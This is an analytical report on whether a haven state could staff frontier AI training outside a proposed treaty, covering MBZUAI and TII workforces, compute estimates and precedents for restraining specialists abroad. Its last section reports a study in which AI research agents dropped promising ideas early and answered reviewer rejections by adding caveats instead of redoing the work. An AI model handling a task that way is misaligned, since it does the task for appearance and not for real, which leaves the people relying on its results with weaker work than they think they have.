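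It would also help to know who did the work on Falcon-H1 and who employed them, which would show whether TII's own staff or another contractor now runs pretraining. The 2023 appendix was informative because another paper gave the authors' employers. TII still looks abroad for research partners, and in November 2025 it announced a partnership with Mila (2025), an AI institute in Quebec. That agreement is between research institutes and doesn't show that TII needs outside help to train a model.

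A larger run would settle most of this. On 4,096 H100s, the same number of chips as in 2023, TII could do 10^25 FLOP in about ten weeks. If its own employees completed such a run, TII would have far more than replaced what it lost when the LightOn group left. If it has the chips and the money but doesn't try, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or the interest.

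## How MBZUAI recruits for its foundation models

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) also trains large models in Abu Dhabi but has staffed them differently from TII. By the end of 2025 it had completed a training run about two-thirds larger than Falcon 180B. More than half of the people who wrote the paper on its previous large model also worked on this run. Many of them came from American institutions. One of the project's two leaders runs the university's laboratory in California.

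### The president's colleagues

Abu Dhabi announced MBZUAI, a university devoted entirely to AI, in 2019, and The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) dates its opening to 2020. Its first undergraduate programme began in 2025, according to MBZUAI (2026), so a four-year degree would produce its first graduates in 2029. Until then, the university can draw only on its master's and doctoral graduates and outside hires.

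MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and had founded Petuum, an American AI company. MBZUAI's first large general-purpose model, K2-65B, relied on both institutions. *LLM360 K2*, the paper about the model, has 25 authors. Thirteen gave MBZUAI as an affiliation, six gave Petuum and five gave Carnegie Mellon, with some overlap. Fourteen had at least one American affiliation.

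The paper on the next model, *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025), came out eleven months later and credits 38 contributors. Fourteen of the earlier 25 authors (56%) are among them. The new list includes five of the six people from Petuum and two researchers who had been at Carnegie Mellon.

This is the closest thing to a retention figure for MBZUAI's model builders, but it probably understates how many stayed, because several of the missing authors are professors who may still work at the university but had no part in the second model. It therefore can't be compared directly with Fortune's figure for the Western developers. TII's staff seems to have changed more between Falcon 180B and Falcon-H1.

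The people who ran the training carried over at about the same rate. *K2-V2* credits eight people with training and infrastructure, and four of them had also worked on K2-65B. Three of those four had an American affiliation when they worked on the earlier model. The newer paper lists everyone under MBZUAI, but that does not show who had become a full-time employee or who had moved to Abu Dhabi.

### A laboratory in Sunnyvale

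In May 2025 the university launched its Institute of Foundation Models and opened a laboratory for it in Sunnyvale, California. The institute also has sites in Abu Dhabi and Paris. Xing said the university expanded to Silicon Valley because the area already had "a talent pool that understands how to scale research into real-world applications" (MBZUAI, 2025).

The website of the Institute of Foundation Models lists the three addresses but not how many people work at each. Some indirect evidence suggests that California matters most for K2. The *K2-V2* paper names two leaders, Xing and Zhengzhong Liu, and gives the contact addresses eric.xing and hector.liu. Hector Liu directs the Sunnyvale laboratory, so he and Zhengzhong Liu are almost certainly the same person. He is also one of the eight people credited with training and infrastructure. Some of his team may well work in Abu Dhabi, but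 a university would be unlikely to put the head of its main model project in California if most of the engineers were elsewhere.

By hiring at its laboratory in Sunnyvale, the university avoids the hardest part of recruitment, which is persuading engineers to emigrate. But engineers there can leave easily, since California generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

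The Sunnyvale laboratory is also subject to American law. American authorities decide whether its foreign staff get visas, and American courts can order it to stop a project. If the United States joined an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted and the UAE did not, the Sunnyvale staff would have to stop working on any banned run, even if the chips were in Abu Dhabi. They could take other jobs in California or move to Abu Dhabi. France could stop work at the Paris site in the same way.

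Such an order might still leave Abu Dhabi with enough people for a catch-up run. If five of the eight training specialists worked in Sunnyvale and one of them agreed to move, Abu Dhabi would have four, one more than the three who ran the pretraining of Falcon 180B. But the actual division between the sites is unknown, and those four might not include anyone who had led a large run.

When the institute released its K2 Horizon models in September 2026, it also published the training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. A team that lost its Californian colleagues would still have this written record of how the models were trained, and so would teams in any other state outside the agreement.

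### From 480 chips to 3,200

The standard formula gives a rough size for the university's main runs. The table includes Jais, a series of Arabic models that it develops with partners:

| Model | Date of paper | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | August 2023 | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| K2-65B | January 2025 | 65 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.7 × 10^23 |
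| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Jais 2 | August 2026 | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9 × 10^23 |

The K2-V2 total includes 12.25 trillion tokens of pretraining and 2.7 trillion of mid-training, a later stage with longer documents and more worked reasoning. The run used eleven times as much computation as K2-65B and about 30% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That is six times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The other three runs in the table would have been below the ceiling but large enough to need approval.

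K2-65B ran on 480 A100 chips that Nvidia hosted and maintained. The team divided the work in the same three ways as the Falcon engineers had, with 8 chips to a layer, 4 stages and 15 copies:

8 × 4 × 15 = 480 chips

For K2-V2 the team used Nvidia's H200. The number of chips follows from the settings in the paper. Each training step used 1,200 stretches of text. Each copy of the model handled 3 of them, so there were 400 copies, and each copy occupied 8 chips:

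(1,200 / 3) × 8 = 3,200 chips

The middle number in the K2-65B sum is gone because the team no longer had to divide the layers into stages. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the A100s used for K2-65B and 40 for the ones that TII rented. Dividing a model into stages takes skill, since some chips sit idle while waiting for others to finish. A team training a model of this size on newer chips can skip that work, so a haven that could buy the latest hardware would need somewhat less expertise than TII needed in 2023.

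Pretraining would have taken about 62 days at 400 trillion operations a second per chip. The team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, which added about 2 FLOP to the usual 6 for each parameter and token. Without this, pretraining would have taken about 47 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the whole job, including mid-training, would have cost around $17 million. That is close to the earlier estimate for Falcon 180B, and a small sum for a government that wants to host frontier training.

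The team used some of what it had learned on K2-65B to write monitoring software for K2-V2. In the earlier run, two spikes in the loss (the model's prediction error) lasted so long that they damaged the model, and the engineers went back to checkpoints from before them. Short spikes did no harm. The software therefore looks at a window of recent steps and restarts training only if the highest loss in the window exceeds one limit and the lowest exceeds another. If the loss jumps for 20 steps in a window of 100, the lowest loss is still normal, so the run continues. If a spike fills the whole window, the software returns to the last good checkpoint and messages the engineers.

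The team also had to correct a decision based on small experiments. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and developers usually reduce it as training goes on. On a trial model with 257 million parameters, reducing it to zero worked slightly better than stopping at a tenth of its peak. The full model was about 270 times larger, and when its rate fell below 1% of the peak, it seemed to stop learning. Somebody had to notice that the loss curve had gone flat when it should still have been falling. The team then held the rate at 1% of its peak.

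K2-V2's 38 contributors include people who worked on post-training, evaluation and project management, so the earlier estimate of 40 pretraining staff for a catch-up run looks high, as it did with Falcon 180B. The paper doesn't include employment histories, so we can't tell from it how many of the pretraining staff need frontier experience.

The institute's largest model is now the biggest version of K2 Horizon. It has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on each token, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. If it was trained on as many tokens as K2-V2, its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what K2-V2 used. Matching K2-V2's training compute would have required about 46 trillion tokens.

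K2 Horizon is still a much better model than its predecessor by at least one measure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduces a post by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, that gave K2 Horizon 47 points on the company's index, 30 more than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis changed the index a few days later, so later scores are not comparable. Better methods may explain much of the gain, but the size of the training run matters too, and that can't be calculated without the number of training tokens.

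### What other developers supplied

In January 2026 the institute, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model that the institute made by training K2-V2 further. The first K2 Think, released in 2025, was built on Qwen2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. MBZUAI (2026) calls the new version "fully sovereign" and says all its training relies on datasets the institute curated.

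The K2-V2 team curated the model's training data, but other companies' models wrote part of it. Nearly 16% of the pretraining mixture, almost 2 trillion tokens, consisted of questions and answers that a model from the French company Mistral had generated from web pages and other documents. For mid-training, the team collected more than 250 million mathematical problems and had models by Alibaba and OpenAI write out solutions. It also added an Nvidia dataset with solutions by DeepSeek's R1.

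Training on other models' solutions appears to have helped K2-V2 a great deal. Before mid-training, it solved none of the problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Afterwards, it could solve more than 80% of them when given 64 attempts at each. The other models' solutions were only part of the new training material, so the improvement can't all be attributed to them.

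A haven could use the same method with an agreement in place, because it could keep any open models it had already downloaded. But if member states stopped releasing stronger ones, the haven would train its next model using the same teacher models as its last one.

The K2-V2 team also had help from Cerebras. At least three of the team's 38 contributors, Gurpreet Gosal, Joel Hestness and Natalia Vassilieva, had worked for the company when they helped to build Jais. They are listed as general contributors, not under training and infrastructure. MBZUAI's own group seems to have run K2-V2 with advice from a supplier, so the university had become more independent since its first large model.

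### Jais and the vendor's machine

*Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the Arabic model. Fourteen of the 31 authors were at MBZUAI, ten at the G42 company Inception and seven at Cerebras. They trained the model on 16 Cerebras machines in Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42 in Santa Clara, California.

A Cerebras machine contains a single chip the size of a dinner plate. A separate memory unit stores all the parameters and sends them to the machines one layer at a time. Each machine processes different text with the same layer and works out how the parameters should change. The network adds up these changes on the way back, and the memory unit applies them. No machine has to hold the whole model, so the customer only has to divide the text among the machines, whereas the Falcon engineers also had to divide the model.

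In effect, G42 and MBZUAI bought a machine that handled much of the work of distributed-training engineers, so their own staff could concentrate on Arabic. They collected 55 billion tokens of Arabic text and translated another 18 billion from English, because there was too little Arabic to train a model of the size they wanted. Their experiments then showed that training on twice as much English as Arabic worked better than training on Arabic alone. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture predicted Arabic text better than a 30-billion-parameter model trained only on Arabic.

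The work was divided much as it was at TII. Local staff handled the data, and a foreign company did the work that people can learn only on large clusters. A newcomer that buys the engineering along with the hardware saves years, but its staff get less practice at running a cluster of ordinary chips. The US government could also have ended the project in a day with an order, since both the machine and the people who maintained it were in the United States. A haven that wanted to use this approach would need the machines on its own territory, and would still depend on Cerebras for repairs and software.

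Three years later Cerebras was still a partner. *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) lists the company alongside MBZUAI and Inception as a developer of the second version, which used about 30 times as much computation as the first. The paper also describes Jais 2 as developed "in the Arab world for the Arab world", although Cerebras is based in California.

Cerebras may have a smaller role in Jais 3. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) names only the university's institute and Inception42 as developers, and says they built it on K2 Horizon. If that is the full list, the university has replaced Cerebras's engineering with its own in about three years. But some of that engineering is done in Sunnyvale, so a US government order could still interrupt the work.

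### What migration figures count

Other evidence suggests that the UAE attracts many AI workers. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the country's concentration of AI talent grew by 121% between 2019 and 2025. It ranks the UAE second in the world for net migration of AI talent.

These figures come from LinkedIn, which classifies members as AI talent based on the skills and job titles in their profiles. Concentration is the share of a country's members who qualify. LinkedIn counts a member as a migrant when the location on their profile changes. Net migration is arrivals minus departures, divided by the number of members in the country, so a small country can rank high with fewer people than a large one.

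Suppose a country has 5 million LinkedIn members and 0.4% of them, or 20,000 people, count as AI talent. If that share grew by 121%, it would reach 0.88%, or about 44,000 people. These starting numbers are invented, and in practice the number of members would change too. A haven that wanted to run frontier pretraining would be looking for 88 people with experience of it. The statistic would be the same whether the extra 24,000 people included all 88 or none of them.

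Most of the people LinkedIn counts as AI talent don't work on frontier training runs. A bank analyst who builds models to detect fraud can qualify, and so can a consultant who sets up chatbots for call centres. Training programmes for ordinary employees may also raise the figure. MBZUAI is training 80,000 federal employees as what WAM calls "agentic AI experts". If a tenth of them added enough AI skills to their profiles, LinkedIn might count 8,000 more people as AI talent, though few of them would have any experience with training clusters.

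The figures can also miss the people who matter most to a haven. An engineer who works for MBZUAI in Sunnyvale lists California as her location on her profile, so she counts toward the American total.

Migration also tends to look high in the UAE because nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. An employer in Dubai who needs a data scientist will usually hire someone from abroad, while one in Germany will often hire a German. Many of these foreign workers leave when their jobs end, since most foreigners need a visa to stay and few become citizens. The yearly figures subtract those who leave, but they don't show how long the rest will stay.

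The figures do favour the UAE somewhat, because an engineer is more likely to accept a job in a country where people like her already live and where her children can go to school in English. Unlike most other possible havens, the UAE wouldn't have to build a town for several hundred recruits, because it already has housing, schools and employers for large numbers of foreign professionals.

MBZUAI opened its laboratory in Sunnyvale near the end of the period in which the UAE's share of AI talent more than doubled. It already had a campus in Abu Dhabi and a government willing to pay, so it would have had less reason to rent offices in California if enough of the people it needed for K2 had been arriving. Xing may have had other reasons, such as being close to American companies and universities, so this is only weak evidence of a shortage. It is still better evidence about frontier engineers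 than the LinkedIn figures, because the university was trying to hire such people.

### Foreign staff and the 2026 conflict

A regional conflict that began in February 2026 gave foreigners in the Gulf a reason to reconsider living there. It is not publicly known how many of MBZUAI's model builders left, or how many candidates turned down offers, because of it. The institute still released K2 Horizon in September and Jais 3 in October. In November it released PAN 2, which generates video of what it predicts will happen after an action, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

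These releases are weak evidence that staff in Abu Dhabi stayed. Work on some of the models may have begun before February. Besides Xing, the person who spoke for both K2 Horizon and PAN 2 was the director of the California laboratory. Engineers there and in Paris could have continued the work even if many of their colleagues in Abu Dhabi had gone home.

Having three sites protects the institute against a war in the Gulf. But if the United States and France joined an agreement, their governments could close the two sites on their territory. A haven could avoid that by moving everyone to its own territory, but then a conflict like the one in 2026 could drive out the whole team at once.

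## How governments have restrained specialists from working abroad

A state that joins an agreement will want to stop its engineers from doing banned training abroad. Governments have tried to restrain specialists before by prosecuting them, requiring licences for their work, refusing to let them leave, and paying them to stay. The closest precedents involve American hackers in the United Arab Emirates, chip engineers in China, and weapons scientists after the collapse of the Soviet Union.

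### Project Raven

From about 2009 an American contractor provided the UAE government with cybersecurity staff. One group, the Raven Team, included former US intelligence workers and helped an Emirati agency break into computers and phones. The contractor had licences for this from the State Department, which controls American exports of military equipment and services.

In late 2015 the UAE government began moving the work to a local company, which press reports have named as DarkMatter. The company did not have enough expertise to take over, so, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, it offered the team's American managers more than the contractor paid them. Those who accepted kept working in the same building at the same terminals. Three of them, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, agreed to switch in October 2015 and had started by January.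 Neither they nor their new employer ever got an American licence.

The UAE recruited the leaders of an experienced team in about three months. None of them had to emigrate, because the contractor had already brought them to the country. A haven that began with a foreign partner's staff might likewise keep some of them by hiring them away before the partner had to leave.

The United States did not settle with the three until September 2021, more than five and a half years after they had changed jobs and almost two years after the last of them had stopped the work. Prosecutors had charged them with conspiring to break the laws on arms exports and computer fraud, and agreed to drop the charges if they met the settlement's terms for three years. The three had to pay $1.685 million between them, an amount based on what the Emirati company had paid them. They also promised never to hold an American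 security clearance or work for the UAE's security services again. The Justice Department called the settlement the first of its kind, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Former US Officials Charged in UAE Hacking Scheme*.

In March 2022 Congress passed a law that bars many former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. It would not have stopped Adams from changing employers, since he had joined the contractor in 2010. It also would not have covered Gericke, who had been in the military but never in an intelligence agency. A cooling-off period is more effective in AI, because methods change quickly and an engineer who has been away from large training runs for 30 months has a lot to relearn.

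Like the Raven managers, AI engineers have rare skills that a Gulf government can afford, which helps a haven recruit them. But the law gives their home state less power to stop them. One of the hacking systems counted as a weapon under American export rules, and the managers had regular training on those rules, so prosecutors had a strong case once they decided to bring it. They would have no such case against someone who trained an ordinary language model for a foreign company.

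### Chip engineers in China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule that covered people as well as goods. "US persons" would need a licence to support the development or production of certain advanced chips in China, and the Bureau would generally presume that it should refuse applications. According to EY (2022), the term covers citizens, permanent residents and people with a few other kinds of residency.

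This rule took effect on 12 October, and companies responded within days. That month, BNN Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that three American suppliers of chip-making machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, had begun withdrawing their staff from China's most advanced memory-chip maker or were preparing to.

The chip suppliers moved quickly because the engineers were their own employees. A large American company has a lot to lose by breaking an export rule, and it can reassign its staff. The Raven managers had already left their American employer, so nobody could recall them. MBZUAI's laboratory in California would be in much the same position as the chip suppliers.

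The withdrawals don't show how much the engineers mattered, because the same rules also cut off sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China. Yangtze Memory lost machines and the people who maintained them at about the same time, but it has kept making chips.

The rule also applied only to US persons. It usually stops applying to an engineer on a temporary work visa once she leaves the United States, and it never covered most of the Taiwanese engineers whom Chinese chip companies had been recruiting for years. Taiwan's *Business Weekly* reported in 2019 that more than 3,000 had gone to work for companies in mainland China, over twice the estimated number of people worldwide with frontier pretraining experience. The best known was Liang Mong-song, a former senior research director at TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, who became co-chief executive of its Chinese rival SMIC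 in 2017.

Taiwan's government has raided Chinese companies that it suspected of secretly recruiting Taiwanese engineers. In 2022 it made passing certain key technologies to China a crime punishable by up to 12 years in prison. It also began requiring some people who work on those technologies with government funding to get permission before travelling to the mainland. By then, many Taiwanese engineers had been in China for years.

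Chip engineers are probably the closest match to AI engineers among these groups. Like AI engineers, they learn much of their work on the job, work for private companies, and can legally sell their skills almost everywhere. But Taiwanese engineers could move to China, where people spoke their language, and fly home at weekends. Most havens would have to offer more than the Chinese companies did to make up for lacking these advantages.

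### Weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons saw their pay collapse. Western governments worried that hostile states would hire them. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to measure that risk by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea and Iran.

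The survey also covered Western research grants, which gave scientists an income if they stayed in Russia and did peaceful work. Scientists who received grants were less likely to say they would consider a job in one of these countries. This is reasonable evidence that the grants helped, but not proof. Scientists who already had friends and collaborators in the West may have found it easier to get a grant and been less interested in moving to North Korea.

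Scientists who say they would consider a job abroad also may not take it. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories. They mostly became traders and handymen in Russian cities. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 scientists from the Soviet biological weapons organisation who had moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but nobody knew how many had gone to states that wanted such weapons. One former institute director wrote in his memoirs that he had been desperate for work in 1992 and had offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

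If AI engineers were as open to such work as the Russian scientists were, a fifth of the pool of 1,400, or 280 people, would consider it. A haven would need to hire 31% of them to fill the 88 experienced posts on a frontier-scale run, or 4% to fill the 12 on a catch-up run. The true share could be higher, since most people would have fewer moral objections to training a language model in Abu Dhabi than to building a bomb in Pyongyang. It could also be lower, because AI engineers are rich and few of them need the work.

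Keeping former Soviet weapons scientists at home was cheap. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion on it between 1991 and 2008, or about $70 million a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*. Several countries funded the best-known programme, the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. It awarded more than $850 million in grants to over 2,700 projects, an average of about $315,000 each, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*.

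AI engineers would cost far more. Paying all 1,400 the $540,000 a year that top engineers at big technology companies average would come to

1,400 × $540,000 ≈ $756 million a year

At that rate, the amount the United States spent over 18 years would last about 19 months. A group of wealthy member states could still afford it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal to fund safer jobs for former AI developers is therefore affordable, but the jobs would also have to be interesting. Some of the Russian grants were meant to keep scientists busy with work they cared about. An engineer who used to run 100,000 chips may not want to spend a decade writing reports on the dangers of that work.

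The grants depended on Russia's cooperation, and in August 2010 its president announced that the country would leave the Moscow centre. The grants also did not address the teaching of foreigners. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration to "brain drain through training", in which foreigners came to institutes in the former Soviet Union to learn. In July 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds. A haven could gain skills the same way by sending its graduates to work at AI companies in member states before an agreement began.

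The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that knowledge could spread through travel and the internet without anyone emigrating. They thought one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do damage. Similarly, one well-informed engineer could save a state outside the agreement a year of failed experiments by telling it which methods work, but couldn't keep its computing cluster running alone.

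### American and Chinese law in late 2026

American law does little to stop an engineer from helping to train models abroad. The 2022 rule on US persons covers making chips, not using them. The nearest equivalent for training is the Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 guidance. Under it, a US person may need a licence to help train a model for a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, if she knows the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance does not cover an American who trains a commercial model for a company in the UAE.

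The United States has relied mostly on export licences for chips. Its export rules restrict transfers of goods, software and technology, and an engineer's travel matters only if she passes on controlled technology, as National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* explains. Information that is already public generally doesn't count. An engineer can't take her employer's code abroad, but she would still know when not to intervene in a training run, and it would be hard to prove that she had exported that knowledge.

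China has long controlled foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. In 2026 it extended these controls to AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, who now need official approval before they go abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The article relies on anonymous sources, who said that officials choose people by their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people the controls cover.

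By late September, Chinese officials had told certain AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to leave the country, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Bloomberg report. An engineer on an approved business trip might still leave for a state outside the agreement, but he would have to leave his family behind.

China also has a new published regulation, State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets officials stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger China's industrial or technological security as a result. The order sets no maximum length for such a ban, and officials can withhold notice of it on security grounds. 宋 and 管 (2026), two Chinese lawyers, point out in their commentary *841 号令深度解读* that the order doesn't require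 citizens in general to get permission to leave. The approvals that DeepSeek's staff need appear to come from a separate, less public system.

These controls would be useful to an agreement that China joined, because officials already have a list of the people who matter and a way to keep them in the country. If China stayed outside, they would help it keep its engineers for frontier training.

The travel restrictions also have a drawback for China. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that the country had done a very good job of bringing talent home, but that these might now be "one way journeys". A Chinese engineer in California who wants to be able to leave China again has a reason not to return. Younger engineers in China may emigrate before they become important enough to put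 on a list.

### Staffing rules in proposed agreements

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research as well as large training runs. Its Article VIII covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored data centres, and improvements in AI chips. Member states must not assist prohibited research anywhere, including by funding, hosting, supervising or teaching. The ban on teaching would close the gap that Russia's institutes left open in the 1990s.

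Each member must also prevent prohibited research "within its jurisdiction". This may not cover a citizen who has moved to a haven, since countries differ in how far they apply their criminal law to citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires each member to extend its criminal law to its nationals wherever they are. An AI agreement could copy this requirement. Without it, an engineer from a state that seldom prosecutes conduct abroad could move to a haven with little legal risk.

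To check compliance, Scher and colleagues propose interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and ordinary intelligence work. They consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Their estimate is several times the 1,400 people with experience of frontier pretraining because it also includes people who could invent a better method without ever having run a large cluster.

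*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, led to another draft treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the treaty's first article, which requires members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" by other members to prevent development in states outside the treaty. The article doesn't mention staff, but a member that cancelled the passports of engineers bound for a state outside the treaty could argue that this was a reasonable measure and that other members must not impede it.

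### Freedom to leave and the reach of the law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Exceptions for national security must be necessary and set out in law. A secret list of engineers who need permission to travel is hard to reconcile with those conditions. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat that Chinese officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without even the basic protections in China's regulation (*China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026). China's internet regulator replied that the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

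A state can avoid much of this problem by regulating the work rather than travel. The American chip rule let engineers live in or visit China, as long as they didn't support certain factories without a licence. It also applied to people who had left before it was introduced. An exit ban can't restrain people who have already left, and rumours of one may prompt others to leave before it takes effect.

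Regulating the work still limits what people may do with their own knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. Scher and colleagues cite the act and acknowledge that its constitutionality is unsettled. They also admit that a government could misuse powers to track researchers. They answer that superintelligence built by a private company would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people, and that narrow rules, international oversight and transparency would reduce the abuse. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. It would also do little to reassure a medical imaging researcher whose government had decided that her work was too general. The draft lets her ask an office for a ruling but doesn't promise a quick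 one.

Enforcement is difficult because a haven has no reason to extradite the people it has recruited. It could also offer them citizenship. Gericke stopped being an American citizen in February 2017, about a year after he joined the Emirati company, and kept working there until late 2018. The settlement still covered him. However, the three men were liable for computer fraud against American targets as well as for the export offences. A former citizen who only trained a model in a haven would be harder to charge.

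Even so, a home state has some leverage over people it cannot arrest, because most of them have property, relatives and future job prospects there. The U.S. Department of Justice offered to book the three at the American embassy in the UAE, which suggests that at least one still lived there. They nonetheless accepted a settlement that made them disclose their families' assets and barred their former employers from paying the penalties for them without permission. A haven could get around this leverage by paying engineers enough in advance that they never needed to go home, provided they were willing to make that choice for their families too.

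A law could prevent a frontier-scale run without deterring everyone. Suppose that 280 of the 1,400 would consider working in a haven. If the threat of prosecution deterred 70% of them, 84 would be left, slightly fewer than the 88 that such a run needs, even if the haven recruited them all. To leave fewer than the 12 needed for a catch-up run, the threat would have to deter 96%. No government in these cases came close to showing that it could deter that large a share, though the Russian evidence suggests that most people who say they would consider such a job never take one.

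## Whether AI agents can replace missing engineers

A haven that can't recruit enough engineers could try to get by with fewer. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that AI agents now do a large part of their engineering. An agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer, reads the results and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. If agents could run a large training job mostly by themselves, laws that deter engineers from moving abroad would matter much less.

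### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. The figure is the share of lines added to production code that the company's records attribute to Claude. It is weak evidence of how much human work remains, because an engineer who spends a day writing instructions and checking the result may not add any lines herself. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

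Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training. Meta's chips were already working at roughly 40% of their maximum speed during the Llama 3 run, so even perfect code could only have made them work about 2.5 times as fast.

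Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index in September 2026 of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work without human involvement.

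The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

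When AI agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in over half of cases. If they succeeded at 70% of all such tasks (an assumed figure), they completed fewer than 35% without help.

These numbers are all self-reported, and they come from companies with many expert staff. An OpenAI researcher who intervenes once in a long task may need only a minute because she can see what has gone wrong, while a beginner in a haven might not notice the problem at all.

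METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very unsure of that share. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

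### Good engineering, poor research

Anthropic's and OpenAI's experts also choose what their agents work on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what happens when agents have to make more of the choices. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and separate credit for renting chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

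The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one of the agents found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The humans had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, and they extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

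The research was much worse. The authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

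Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control. However, a second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

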